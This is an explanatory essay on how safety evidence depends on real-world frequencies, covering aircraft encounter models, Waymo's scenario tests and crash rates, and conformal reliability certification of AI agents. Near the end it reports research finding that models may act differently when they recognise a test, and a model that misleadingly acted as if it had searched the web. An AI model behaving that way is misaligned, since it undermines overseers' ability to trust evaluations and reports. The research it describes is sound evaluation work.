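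RTCA, the US body that writes aviation standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. By the time of the 2025 review, ACAS Xa had a published performance standard and a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order setting requirements for manufacturers. The rules still required TCAS on large aircraft, and the reviewers expect both systems to be in use for a long time. They also see a need for ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025 even though TCAS worked as intended.

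### Why aviation could measure its frequencies

Lincoln Laboratory had millions of flight hours, whereas TNO's test car supplied 63 hours of driving. Safety rules partly explain the difference. Collision avoidance systems need transponders to detect other aircraft, so the rules requiring these systems on large aircraft also helped make those aircraft easy to record. TCAS and ACAS X also broadcast a message whenever they tell a pilot to manoeuvre.

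Modelling aircraft encounters is also a smaller problem than modelling road driving. An encounter model has to describe two aircraft for less than a minute, and the system under test receives distances, bearings and altitudes, which are much easier to simulate than camera images. The outcome is as easy to judge as in a reactor test, because only the distance between the aircraft matters.

Lincoln Laboratory offered its probability tables and sampling software to others in 2008, and many later models are in a public online repository. EUROCONTROL could therefore adapt the American model instead of starting from scratch, and outside teams checked sample encounters with their own simulators. Researchers can also test competing systems on the same encounters, which makes it easier to tell whether a difference comes from the system or from the mix of encounters.

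### Can one model stand in for low altitudes?

The original models start at 500 feet above the ground or higher, so they leave out the airspace below 500 feet, where many small drones fly. Underhill and Weinert (2021), in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, tested whether models of different aircraft can substitute for one another below 5,000 feet. They compared seven models of aircraft flying independently of each other.

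One model was built from radar network data and combined all types of aircraft that used the transponder code for visual flight. The other six were built from positions broadcast by aircraft and extended down to 50 feet. Three of these six covered flights using the visual flight code, with one model each for helicopters, single-engine aeroplanes and multi-engine aeroplanes. The other three covered the same aircraft types using other codes.

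The researchers drew a million three-minute flight paths from each model. For pairs of variables, they calculated how often paths from two models fell in the same ranges. They treated an overlap of at least 85% as strong and 50% or less as poor, thresholds they chose by judgement. The table compares the general radar model with the helicopter models.

| Pair of variables | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Altitude and airspace class | 50% |
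| Speed and altitude | 50% |
| Speed and airspace class | 76% |
| Turn rate and acceleration | 86% |
| Turn rate and vertical rate | 93% |

Helicopters manoeuvre much like small aeroplanes but fly lower and more slowly. More than half of the helicopter observations were between 500 and 1,200 feet, compared with less than a quarter for every other model. The general model matched single-engine aeroplanes closely and multi-engine ones poorly. Underhill and Weinert conclude that the models are not interchangeable. If an overlap of 50% means that half the cases would have to move to a different cell, a coverage bound calibrated on the wrong model could fall by up to 50 percentage points.

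The models describe how each type of aircraft flies, but not how many of each type are in a given area. Without traffic densities, Underhill and Weinert find it hard to justify weighting one model more than another, so they recommend that a system meet the performance requirements on each model separately. The result then holds for any mix of aircraft types, as with separate conformal thresholds, but still depends on the frequencies within each model.

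Aircraft without transponders are harder to represent because none of the seven models includes them. Underhill and Weinert assume that models of aircraft flying by sight can represent them, though they are less confident about multi-engine aeroplanes. They point out that the general radar model closely matches the single-engine model built from broadcast positions. This is evidence that the choice of recording system matters little, but both data sets contain only aircraft with transponders. An earlier comparison with radar tracks of aircraft that sent no transponder signal supports the assumption more directly, but only for conventional aeroplanes.

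### New aircraft and invented frequencies

Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2008 that their data contained few, if any, unmanned aircraft. They expected the model to suit drones that air traffic controllers handle exactly like other aircraft, but to need adjusting for any others. For example, researchers can change the distribution of one aircraft's speed and redraw the remaining variables while preserving their relationships. But they need to know the new speeds, and the old relationships may not apply to the new aircraft.

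There were almost no encounters between two drones to record, so Weinert (2019), in *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data*, used maps instead. He assumed that drones would inspect structures such as power lines, railways, pipelines and wind turbines, and calculated how close together these are in 16 US states and territories, using about 2.7 trillion pairs of points. The calculation showed more potential ways for drones to meet in New York than in Nevada, but it counts a power line equally whether a drone inspects it daily or once in ten years. Weinert explicitly left the frequency of encounters out of the study. Weinert, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, also use open geographic data, but to generate flight paths for small drones.

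Air taxis present a similar problem. For tests of ACAS Xr, Adami, Calhoun and colleagues (2021), in *Encounter Generation, Simulation, and Analysis*, combined proposed air-taxi and cargo routes with 21 days of traffic data from Southern California in 2017. The flights on the proposed routes are forecasts, not observed traffic. The 2025 review accepts that engineers must rely on expert knowledge when a new aircraft type has too few recorded flights.

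Engineers sometimes choose the frequencies for convenience. In a 2022 study, Katz and colleagues tested whether aircraft could avoid collisions by changing speed instead of turning or climbing. One of their encounter sets pairs a hovering helicopter with a passing aeroplane. They made every direction of approach equally likely so that the set would be varied. The risk ratio was 0.028 for vertical manoeuvres, 0.172 for turns and 0.209 for speed changes.

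The last figure depends heavily on the uniform directions. Speed changes failed mostly when the two aircraft were head-on or one was overtaking the other, because slowing down on a collision course only delays the collision. The risk would be higher along a narrow flight corridor, where such encounters may be common, and lower where most traffic crosses from the side. The international target against an aircraft without a collision avoidance system is 0.18, which lies between the figures for turns and speed changes. The hovering set alone is not enough to tell whether either method would meet that target in real use. The study's general conclusion is better supported, because speed changes also had risk ratios 6 to 69 times as high as those of the other methods on the set based on radar data.

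Another set, for measuring unnecessary alerts, has uniformly distributed miss distances. On this set, speed changes caused three to four times as many alerts as the other methods. This compares the methods fairly on the same encounters, but it does not give the number of alerts per flight hour.

Underhill and colleagues argue that safety requirements for drones should not be based only on estimated encounter rates, because US rules require a pilot to give way to another aircraft however rarely the two would meet. They therefore compare a drone's performance in encounters with that of human pilots who watch for each other. This comparison doesn't require the encounter rate, but the average performance still depends on which encounters the researchers simulate.

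### Traffic recorded with the old system on board

An encounter model should describe what aircraft would do without a collision avoidance system, but many of the recorded aircraft had one, TCAS. If a pilot climbed because TCAS advised it, the radar track shows a wider miss than would otherwise have occurred. A model built from that track includes the avoiding manoeuvre as ordinary flying, so it can understate both the collision risk without TCAS and the benefit of a new system.

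Kochenderfer and colleagues could not tell from their data which pilots were responding to TCAS, so they left those pilots' manoeuvres in the data. They expected little bias because American pilots followed TCAS advice fairly rarely. EUROCONTROL had recorded messages from some of the aircraft and removed the effect of TCAS where it had a message. This method is better, but it leaves in the TCAS manoeuvres for which the receivers recorded no message.

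Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa may change traffic again. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer instructions to manoeuvre, so future radar tracks will contain fewer of these manoeuvres. Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to collision avoidance. By 2022, the earlier European models were more than a decade old. Since they were built, more aircraft had begun to fly above 39,000 feet, some airlines' aircraft descended more slowly, and pilots could choose more direct routes. The new model uses data from 2015 and 2016 plus one day in 2018, and is not designed to predict future traffic.

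EUROCONTROL therefore recommends monitoring ACAS Xa in service. In the United States, a programme already collects the messages that TCAS broadcasts when it tells a pilot to manoeuvre, together with the tracks of nearby aircraft. Researchers could use similar records from ACAS X to check whether the situations in which it intervenes are as common as the model predicted. But they would again need the full radar data to test the predicted frequency of encounters in which it does not intervene.

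## Waymo's collision avoidance tests: a scenario library without frequencies

Aviation researchers could draw on decades of radar records, but a company about to open a driverless taxi service in a new city has seen few of the dangerous situations its cars will meet there. Waymo tests its software on thousands of such situations before its cars drive without a person behind the wheel. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. It states that the scenarios are not weighted by how likely they are to occur, and that the tests do not aim to estimate a crash rate.

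The tests support a competence claim, which is about how well the car handles a kind of situation once it arises. A rate claim is about how often something goes wrong in use, such as the number of crashes per million miles. A coverage bound is a rate claim because it limits how often prediction sets miss the right answer.

### The case for leaving frequencies out

A driving examiner fails a learner who ignores a pedestrian at a crossing, regardless of how many pedestrians the learner is likely to meet. One reason to test cars in the same way is that a good average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose children running into the road make up 1% of conflicts, and an automated car hits the child in 60% of them, compared with 20% for an attentive driver. This adds only 0.4 percentage points to the car's collisions per conflict, so a slightly larger improvement in everyday lane changes would make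 the car's average better than the driver's.

Comparing the car with a reference driver in each group of conflicts prevents this, and the comparison does not require frequencies. Let $f_k$ be the probability that the car crashes in a conflict from group $k$, $r_k$ the same probability for the reference driver, and $q_k$ the group's share of real conflicts. If $f_k$ is no larger than $r_k$ in every group, then

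$$q_1f_1+q_2f_2+\dots+q_Kf_K\;\le\;q_1r_1+q_2r_2+\dots+q_Kr_K$$

whatever the shares are. Separate conformal thresholds for each cell work for the same reason. A company and a regulator could disagree about every exposure rate and still accept the conclusion, which would also remain valid if the mix of groups changed.

The inequality assumes that the car and the reference driver face the same conflicts. Testers can arrange this in simulation, but on the road a car's own driving affects how many conflicts it meets, so it could crash more often than a careful driver even if it handled each conflict better.

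### How Waymo builds the library

The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent braking or swerving. They leave out failures of the car's own equipment, such as a broken sensor, which Waymo examines separately. Engineers build the library in four steps.

1. Using their knowledge of the car and its planned service area, they list combinations of road user, road layout, traffic signals and manoeuvre. They remove any that fall outside the operating domain or cannot lead to a conflict, and add complications such as a low sun or a blocked view.
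2. They compare the list with national databases of human crashes, recordings of crashes and near-crashes, and Waymo's own driving data. These sources also provide realistic speeds and accelerations.
3. They stage concrete versions on a test track and record the sensor data, or generate the data artificially. They then run the new software on these data in simulation.
4. When test drives on public roads reveal a conflict that the library lacks, they add it.

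For San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo started from its scenario library for Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, and searched its driving data for differences between the areas. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. In the two new areas, scooter and skateboard riders passed close to the car at speed 17 times as often as in Chandler. In response, the engineers added scenarios such as a pedestrian breaking away from a crowd. They used frequencies to decide which scenarios to include, but not to weight them.

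The resulting library had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 safety groups by type of conflict and the other road user involved. One group, for example, covers vehicles that cut across the car's path from the side, whether turning left, turning right or going straight.

### The NIEON reference driver

Waymo compares its car with a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The model's response time comes from data on human drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began. It has the form

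$$\text{response time}=a+b\times\text{ramp-up time},$$

where the ramp-up time measures how long the surprising event takes to unfold. A car that swerves abruptly therefore gets a faster response than one that drifts slowly out of its lane. Waymo can make the model quicker by lowering $a$, and it uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

The testers simulate the NIEON model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best outcome. A human driver would have to choose one without knowing how it would turn out. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives as attentively as NIEON all the time.

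To pass, the car must do at least as well as the model on two measures in each safety group, in all vehicle conflicts combined, and in all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined. The first measure is collisions, excluding those in which the car is stationary or another vehicle hits only its rear. The second is collisions likely enough to cause serious injury, with a threshold of 5% estimated probability for crashes between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

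Waymo's software passed on both counts for San Francisco and Phoenix. Kusano and colleagues do not give scores for individual groups, so readers cannot tell how narrowly it passed in any of them. When the team ran the same software about ten times, small timing differences in the simulator changed the collision score by at most 1.5% of a group's scenarios in 95% of comparisons. In a group of average size, that is about six collisions, which is enough to reverse a close result.

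*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler over ten years and puts the Waymo software in place of the driver who had to respond. The software prevented 12 of 16 crashes, and the NIEON model prevented 10. The estimated reduction in serious injury risk was 93% for Waymo and 84% for NIEON. A difference of two crashes could easily be chance, but Waymo also had the lower injury risk in all 16 cases. The set contains only crashes that people failed to avoid, so it leaves out situations that people handle easily and the software does not.

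### French guidance on specific scenarios

The French transport ministry also accepts tests without frequencies, but as a supplement. *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), from the ministry's transport directorate (DGITM), distinguishes two approaches. In the weighted approach, engineers give each scenario a frequency and a severity and add up the risk. In the other, they examine how the system responds to specific scenarios, however often these occur.

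A scenario may deserve such treatment because it is rare but critical, represents a whole family of scenarios, or is familiar from driving lessons. Non-experts can understand such a test, much as they understand a driving licence. DGITM gives another reason to treat traffic law this way. If engineers included red lights and police signals in a weighted total, they would be accepting some probability of breaking the law.

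DGITM is more cautious than Waymo about separate pass marks for parts of the operating domain. It prefers one overall safety target, with the safety level at night or in rain published for information, because a full weighted analysis of every subset would be too cumbersome. It also suggests that an authority could define a standard set of scenarios with prescribed frequencies and use it to recalculate each system's safety. This would make manufacturers' results comparable, but they would predict real crashes only if the prescribed frequencies were realistic.

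### The frequency question inside a group

A safety group contains many variations, and its score is an average over the ones the engineers chose. In an invented example, a group covers pedestrians who step out from behind a vehicle, with 100 scenarios for parked cars and 100 for double-parked delivery trucks.

| Variation | Scenarios | Collisions, automated car | Collisions, reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|
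| Parked car | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| Delivery truck | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Whole group | 200 | 40 | 45 |

The automated car passes, with 40 collisions against 45 for the reference driver. But if trucks account for 70% of such conflicts in the city, the automated car would crash in 24% of the conflicts and the reference driver in 21.5%. The pass holds for real traffic only if trucks account for no more than 60% of these conflicts. Splitting the group in two would expose the problem, but the same question would arise within each half, for example about the mix of dark and light clothing.

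The mix of scenarios within a group depends on how well they separate good responses from poor ones, and Waymo does not choose it to match traffic. Waymo runs several versions of the NIEON model with faster and slower responses, and its engineers add scenarios if the versions' failure rates in a group do not differ significantly. This makes the group a sensitive test of driving skill. It also limits the scope for favouring Waymo's own car, because the check uses only the model's results.

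Kusano and colleagues argue that adding scenarios that are very easy or impossible for the model would not affect the comparison, since the car and the model would have the same outcome. For easy scenarios, this assumes that they are also easy for the car. Suppose 99% of real conflicts are easy, and the model crashes only in a fifth of the other 1%. Its crash probability is then 0.2% per conflict. A car that crashes in a tenth of the hard conflicts, but also in 0.2% of the easy ones, has a crash probability of about 0.3%. Its crash rate would be half the model's in a library of hard cases, but about 50% higher than the model's on the road. Waymo relies on other methods to find failures in easy scenarios, including simulations that replay large amounts of recorded driving with new software.

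The groups must also be complete. Waymo checked this with 419 simulated collisions, based on moments when a test driver had taken over from the software on a public road. The library did not cover 106 of them, or 25%, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. The 25% is an estimate of the share of road events that the library misses, and a share that large would rule out a useful 90% bound from group-weighted conformal prediction. The engineers added scenarios for the missing events, but measuring how much was still missing would require a new sample.

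### Crash rates from the road

Waymo's evidence on crash rates comes from its driverless service. The cars encounter each situation as often as it occurs on their trips, so Waymo's own crash rate needs no frequency weights. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table compares its rate of crashes with any reported injury, per million miles, with the rate for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

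| Area | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about three instead of 58. The injury benchmark includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries have no such correction.

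An independent study found broadly similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

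### Adjusting the benchmark to where the cars drive

Dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison fair if the miles are in different places, a point also made in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026). A taxi service spends more time in busy districts than the average driver does. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, the source of Waymo's adjustment, divide each area into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. If $q_s$ is the share of Waymo's miles in map cell $s$ and $\lambda_s$ is the number of human crashes per mile there, then

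$$\text{adjusted human rate}=q_1\lambda_1+q_2\lambda_2+\dots+q_S\lambda_S .$$

This is the crash rate human drivers would have if they distributed their driving as Waymo does. Chen and colleagues also write it as a sum over human crashes, with each crash weighted by Waymo's share of miles in its cell divided by the human share. Weighted conformal prediction uses the same ratio.

In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The factor was 1.14 in the Phoenix area and 1.21 in Los Angeles, though the rate of serious injury crashes in Los Angeles hardly changed. If the IIHS benchmark for San Francisco is a plain average for the whole city, applying the factor of 1.38 would change the 35% reduction there to about 53%.

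The factor also changed as the service grew. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, so the factor was below 1 at that stage. Comparing Waymo with a plain city average would have overstated its safety at first and understated it after the service expanded into the busier north-east.

The adjustment does not correct for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. In San Francisco, Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers in 2016. Chen and colleagues estimate that correcting for time alone would raise the human injury crash rate by 5%, so leaving it out slightly understates Waymo's advantage there. Leaving out weather could overstate it, because Waymo's cars do not operate in very heavy rain or fog, while the benchmark includes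 human crashes in such conditions. Chen and colleagues say these conditions are uncommon in the cities they studied, but there are no human mileage data to measure the effect.

Differences within a map cell also remain, since one cell can contain both a busy main road and quiet side streets. The researchers could not use much smaller cells because the mileage data leave out many local roads and police reports do not always give exact locations.

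These gaps matter less when the difference in crash rates is large. As a rough check, removing the mid-2024 adjustment factors for injury crashes from the current benchmarks would reduce Waymo's advantage from 90% to 86% in San Francisco and from 65% to 54% in Los Angeles. An unmeasured factor would need to have a much larger effect than location to account for the whole difference.

### From past miles to the next release

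In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues call performance on the road the gold standard. But the road record pools many software versions, and a new version has no record of its own. Scenario tests can check the new version before release, but to apply the old crash rate to it, Waymo has to assume that nothing has become worse in ways the tests miss.

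The two kinds of evidence also use different reference drivers. The scenario tests compare the car with NIEON, while the crash rates compare it with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for drivers like NIEON because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. The crash rates therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but they don't show whether the cars would crash less often than a driver who is always attentive.

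Waymo has still driven too few miles to compare its death rate reliably with that of human drivers. At the US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over Waymo's total distance would lead to about three deaths. A fleet as dangerous as that average would have about a 4% chance of covering the distance without a death.

Driving on other roads would change the mix of conflicts. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles, also reports the largest reduction at intersections. If these two crash types swapped shares in the human benchmark and Waymo's reduction for each type stayed the same, its overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 71%. Front-to-rear crashes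 include those in which another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind, which the scenario tests leave out of their collision count.

Other companies' crash rates are harder to study because federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types in all reporting companies' driverless crashes with the mix among human drivers. This needs no mileage, but it does not give crash rates, and the mix alone could be misleading. For example, front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of those in the human benchmark, even though Waymo has about half as many of them per mile as human drivers do.

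## An AI agent certified on a benchmark: exchangeable with which future cases?

Waymo's engineers can list the road users and manoeuvres their cars are likely to meet. Developers of AI agents, programs that use a language model to answer questions or carry out tasks, have no comparable list. They often test on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with checkable answers. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, derives a conformal guarantee from such a test. The guarantee applies to further questions from the same benchmark, and these questions may differ greatly from what users ask.

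### From repeated answers to a reliability level

The procedure needs no access to the inside of the model.

1. Ask the system the same question several times. The main experiments use ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same, such as "42" and "42.0", and rank the groups by size.
3. For each of $n$ calibration questions, record the rank of the right answer as the score. If the system never gave the right answer, the score is infinite.
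4. Count the questions on which the most frequent answer was right, and divide by $n+1$.

The result is the reliability level. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had the right answer in first place on 474 of 500 GSM8K calibration questions, so its level is 474/501, or 94.6%. The table's last column shows how often its most frequent answer was right on separate test questions.

| Benchmark | Content | Calibration questions | Reliability level | Right on test questions |
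|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 82 | 69.9% | 64.6% |
| BigBench MovieRec | Film recommendations | 125 | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| MMLU | Multiple choice in 57 subjects | 500 | 83.4% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 500 | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Open-ended questions | 408 | 96.8% | 97.6% |

Mouzouni also tested smaller and open-weight models, whose levels went as low as 66.5%. All the experiments use single questions, and Mouzouni leaves agents that work through many steps for future work.

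Mouzouni calls the level a lower bound on later accuracy, at most $1/(n+1)$ away from the test result. But the test result is 5.3 percentage points below the level on HumanEval and 3.6 points below on MMLU. The conformal proof requires an error rate chosen in advance, whereas here the calibration results determine it. The level slightly underestimates accuracy on average over calibration sets, but any one set can overestimate it. For a lower limit on HumanEval, a developer could use a binomial confidence interval, which gives about 61% at 95% confidence.

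The paper also tests prediction sets of the system's most frequent answers, with a fixed target of 90%. For GPT-4.1, these sets contained the right answer on only 83.8% of MMLU questions, 79.2% of BigBench questions and 70.7% of HumanEval questions, although a later table gives 97.9% for MMLU with the same model and target. The shortfall is consistent with the conformal theorem, because the experiments returned only answers that the system had produced. If more than a tenth of the questions never get a right answer from the system, a valid 90% method has to return every possible answer. Mouzouni acknowledges that the method gives no guarantee at this target on these three benchmarks.

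### Why a random split is always exchangeable

Mouzouni remarks that random subsampling from any fixed dataset gives exchangeability, however the dataset was built. This is correct, and the proof takes one line. Suppose a developer draws $n+1$ questions without replacement from a benchmark of $N$, and treats the last as the new case. Every ordered list of $n+1$ different questions then has the same probability,

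$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)\cdots(N-n)} .$$

*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) gives the simplest case of exchangeability, in which drawing A and then B is as likely as drawing B and then A. The formula does not include the content of the questions, so the rank argument behind the coverage bound would still work if they were all trick questions.

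The only randomness is in the draw, so the bound covers only the collection the developer drew from. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) describes a setting where such a bound is useful because chemists evaluate a random selection of molecules from a fixed drug library and want to know about the rest. An agent developer, by contrast, already has the answers to the rest of the benchmark. After calibration on 82 HumanEval problems, the guarantee covers the other 82, which come with tests that check any solution. For MMLU, Mouzouni drew 1,000 questions from the full test set, so the guarantee covers that set. Neither draw included questions from users.

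GPT-4.1's level depends on which benchmarks the developer pools. The five together contain 3,800 questions, including the 1,000 from MMLU, and its level on a random split of the pool would be about 88.5%. If the developer left out HumanEval and BigBench, it would rise to 91.6%. Both splits are exchangeable, but a user who asks only for programs like those in HumanEval would get a correct first answer about 70% of the time.

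Mouzouni warns that the levels would not transfer to user queries unlike those in the benchmark, and advises developers to calibrate on queries from their own domain. People would need to check only 50 to 100 answers. This is good advice, but with 50 checks and a true accuracy of 90%, chance can move the measured accuracy by about eight points either way.

### What the proposed correction would require

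Mouzouni proposes weighted conformal prediction for mild shifts, but none of the experiments uses it. To apply it, a developer would have to know the weights for questions written in ordinary language, and the benchmark would have to include every kind of question that users ask.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that the shift is often large. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of a model at work came from tests or real use. It classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records in each of six groups of tests. It relied largely on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions.

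The detector classified 94.6% of real conversations as real, but at most 1.1% of the records in any of these groups. To represent those conversations, these few records would need an average weight of about 85 or more. In two of the groups, it classified every record as a test, so the required weight would be infinite.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and reweighting the questions cannot correct for that. GPT-5.2's written reasoning discussed the oversight process in 62% and 76% of cases in two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

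*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the unknown ratio by giving more weight to calibration prompts that are close to the new prompt. In tests on MMLU, this method's coverage was more reliable than that of standard conformal prediction. Because the tests used benchmark questions, they are weak evidence about coverage on users' requests.

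### A taxonomy of tasks in place of an operating domain

Unlike aircraft encounters, the tasks people give to an agent have no agreed set of parameters, so researchers create their own taxonomies. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) uses 171 categories, divided among six features such as task type, technical domain and user role, but 51.8% of its 20,000 recorded sessions have no task type. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) sorts messages into 16 types, and three language models agreed on only 76.1% of the labels. Scenario coverage of 100% therefore means only that a benchmark includes cases from every category someone chose, as judged by a particular classifier.

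Shi and colleagues used their taxonomy to compare real requests with SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents mostly fix problems in existing software. They sampled sessions at random from online traffic in June and July 2026 and identified 14,603 as related to code. For comparison, they pooled 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench. Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the benchmark tasks but only 13.8% of the real coding sessions that had a task type. Across the detailed task types, 79% of the cases in one set would have to change type for its mix to match the other's.

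The guarantee can fall by this whole distance, as it can when the operating shares are wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) also proves this limit for language models' use of tools. A 90% coverage bound from SWE-bench would therefore guarantee at most 11% coverage for the real sessions, although actual coverage would probably fall by much less.

The distance also depends on how unlabelled sessions are treated. Shi and colleagues report 72% for broad task types, counting unlabelled sessions as a separate category. Among labelled sessions alone, programming accounts for 100% of SWE-bench and 53.1% of real use, so the distance is 47%.

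The researchers then selected 300 real requests by filling quotas based on the shares in the traffic. The distance fell to 2.3% or less on each feature, although combinations of features may still differ. The final benchmark has 129 tasks because they removed trivial edits and requests that depended on private files or services they could not reproduce. Users also ask for trivial edits, so an agent's success rate on the 129 tasks may differ from its success rate in use, even if the categories have the right shares.

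Slinko and colleagues, at the software company JetBrains, found a similar mismatch in 4,782 sessions. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but about 45% of developers' messages. They made the benchmark more like real use by splitting each task into several messages and adding questions about the code. Splitting alone scored 59.6 on their similarity scale from 0 to 100, and adding the questions raised the score to 77.8. Splitting roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but did not consistently change how many tasks they solved. Three public collections of sessions had noticeably different mixes, so the researchers recommend that each benchmark state which use it represents.

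*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly proposes weighting benchmark tasks by their share of deployment instead of equally. The mix of tasks may matter less if developers only want to rank models. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), tasks built from existing benchmarks were 10.4 points harder on average than tasks built from real-world records, but the 24 entries ranked almost identically on both.

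### Failure rates in selected and sampled conversations

Williams and colleagues measured how much failure rates differ between a test suite and real use. The suite, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. The data on real use came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. The table shows part of the comparison for GPT-5.4.

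| Unwanted content | Failures in the suite | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Suite rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

Failure rates are expected to be higher in a suite of difficult prompts than in real use, but the ratio between the two varies so much that no single correction factor would work. Graphic violence is 2.5 times as common as sexual content in the suite, while sexual content is eight times as common as graphic violence in real use. All the prompts came from users, so the difference is due to which ones OpenAI selected.

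The researchers also tried to convert suite results into real rates. For each category, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the two rates for three earlier models, then used it to predict the real rate for GPT-5.4. For help with non-violent crime, they predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

Their alternative, deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of conversations with an older model. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it. The simulation predicted 12.0 failures per 100,000 for the same category and was more accurate than the converted suite results in six of nine categories. In 13 cases where a real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between successive models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the suite seven times. Three of the suite's six errors were ties, because it found no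 extremist content from any of the models.

Overall, simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor. Its largest error was for a behaviour in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. The sample left out business customers, programming sessions in OpenAI's Codex and conversations with attached files, so the predictions apply mainly to ordinary ChatGPT use.

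### Users and programs that respond to the agent

An agent can change the requests it receives, so even a perfect sample of past requests can become out of date. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes such cases with a data distribution that depends on the deployed model. For example, customers may change their finances to get a better score from a credit model. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) study calibration under this feedback.

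People also change how they use an agent as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's study of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions and gave it more freedom over time. A calibration set from the first month would therefore contain too few unsupervised sessions to represent later use.

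Within a session, each of the agent's replies affects what the user asks next. The programs the agent calls add variation too, since a long task can involve hundreds of calls. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected failures of these programs often cause misaligned behaviour, so the operational profile should also include how often such failures occur.

To estimate the effect of shifts in conversations over time, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use and from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The shift alone changed the estimated failure rates by at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for a model with substantially new abilities, because people might use such a model for different tasks.
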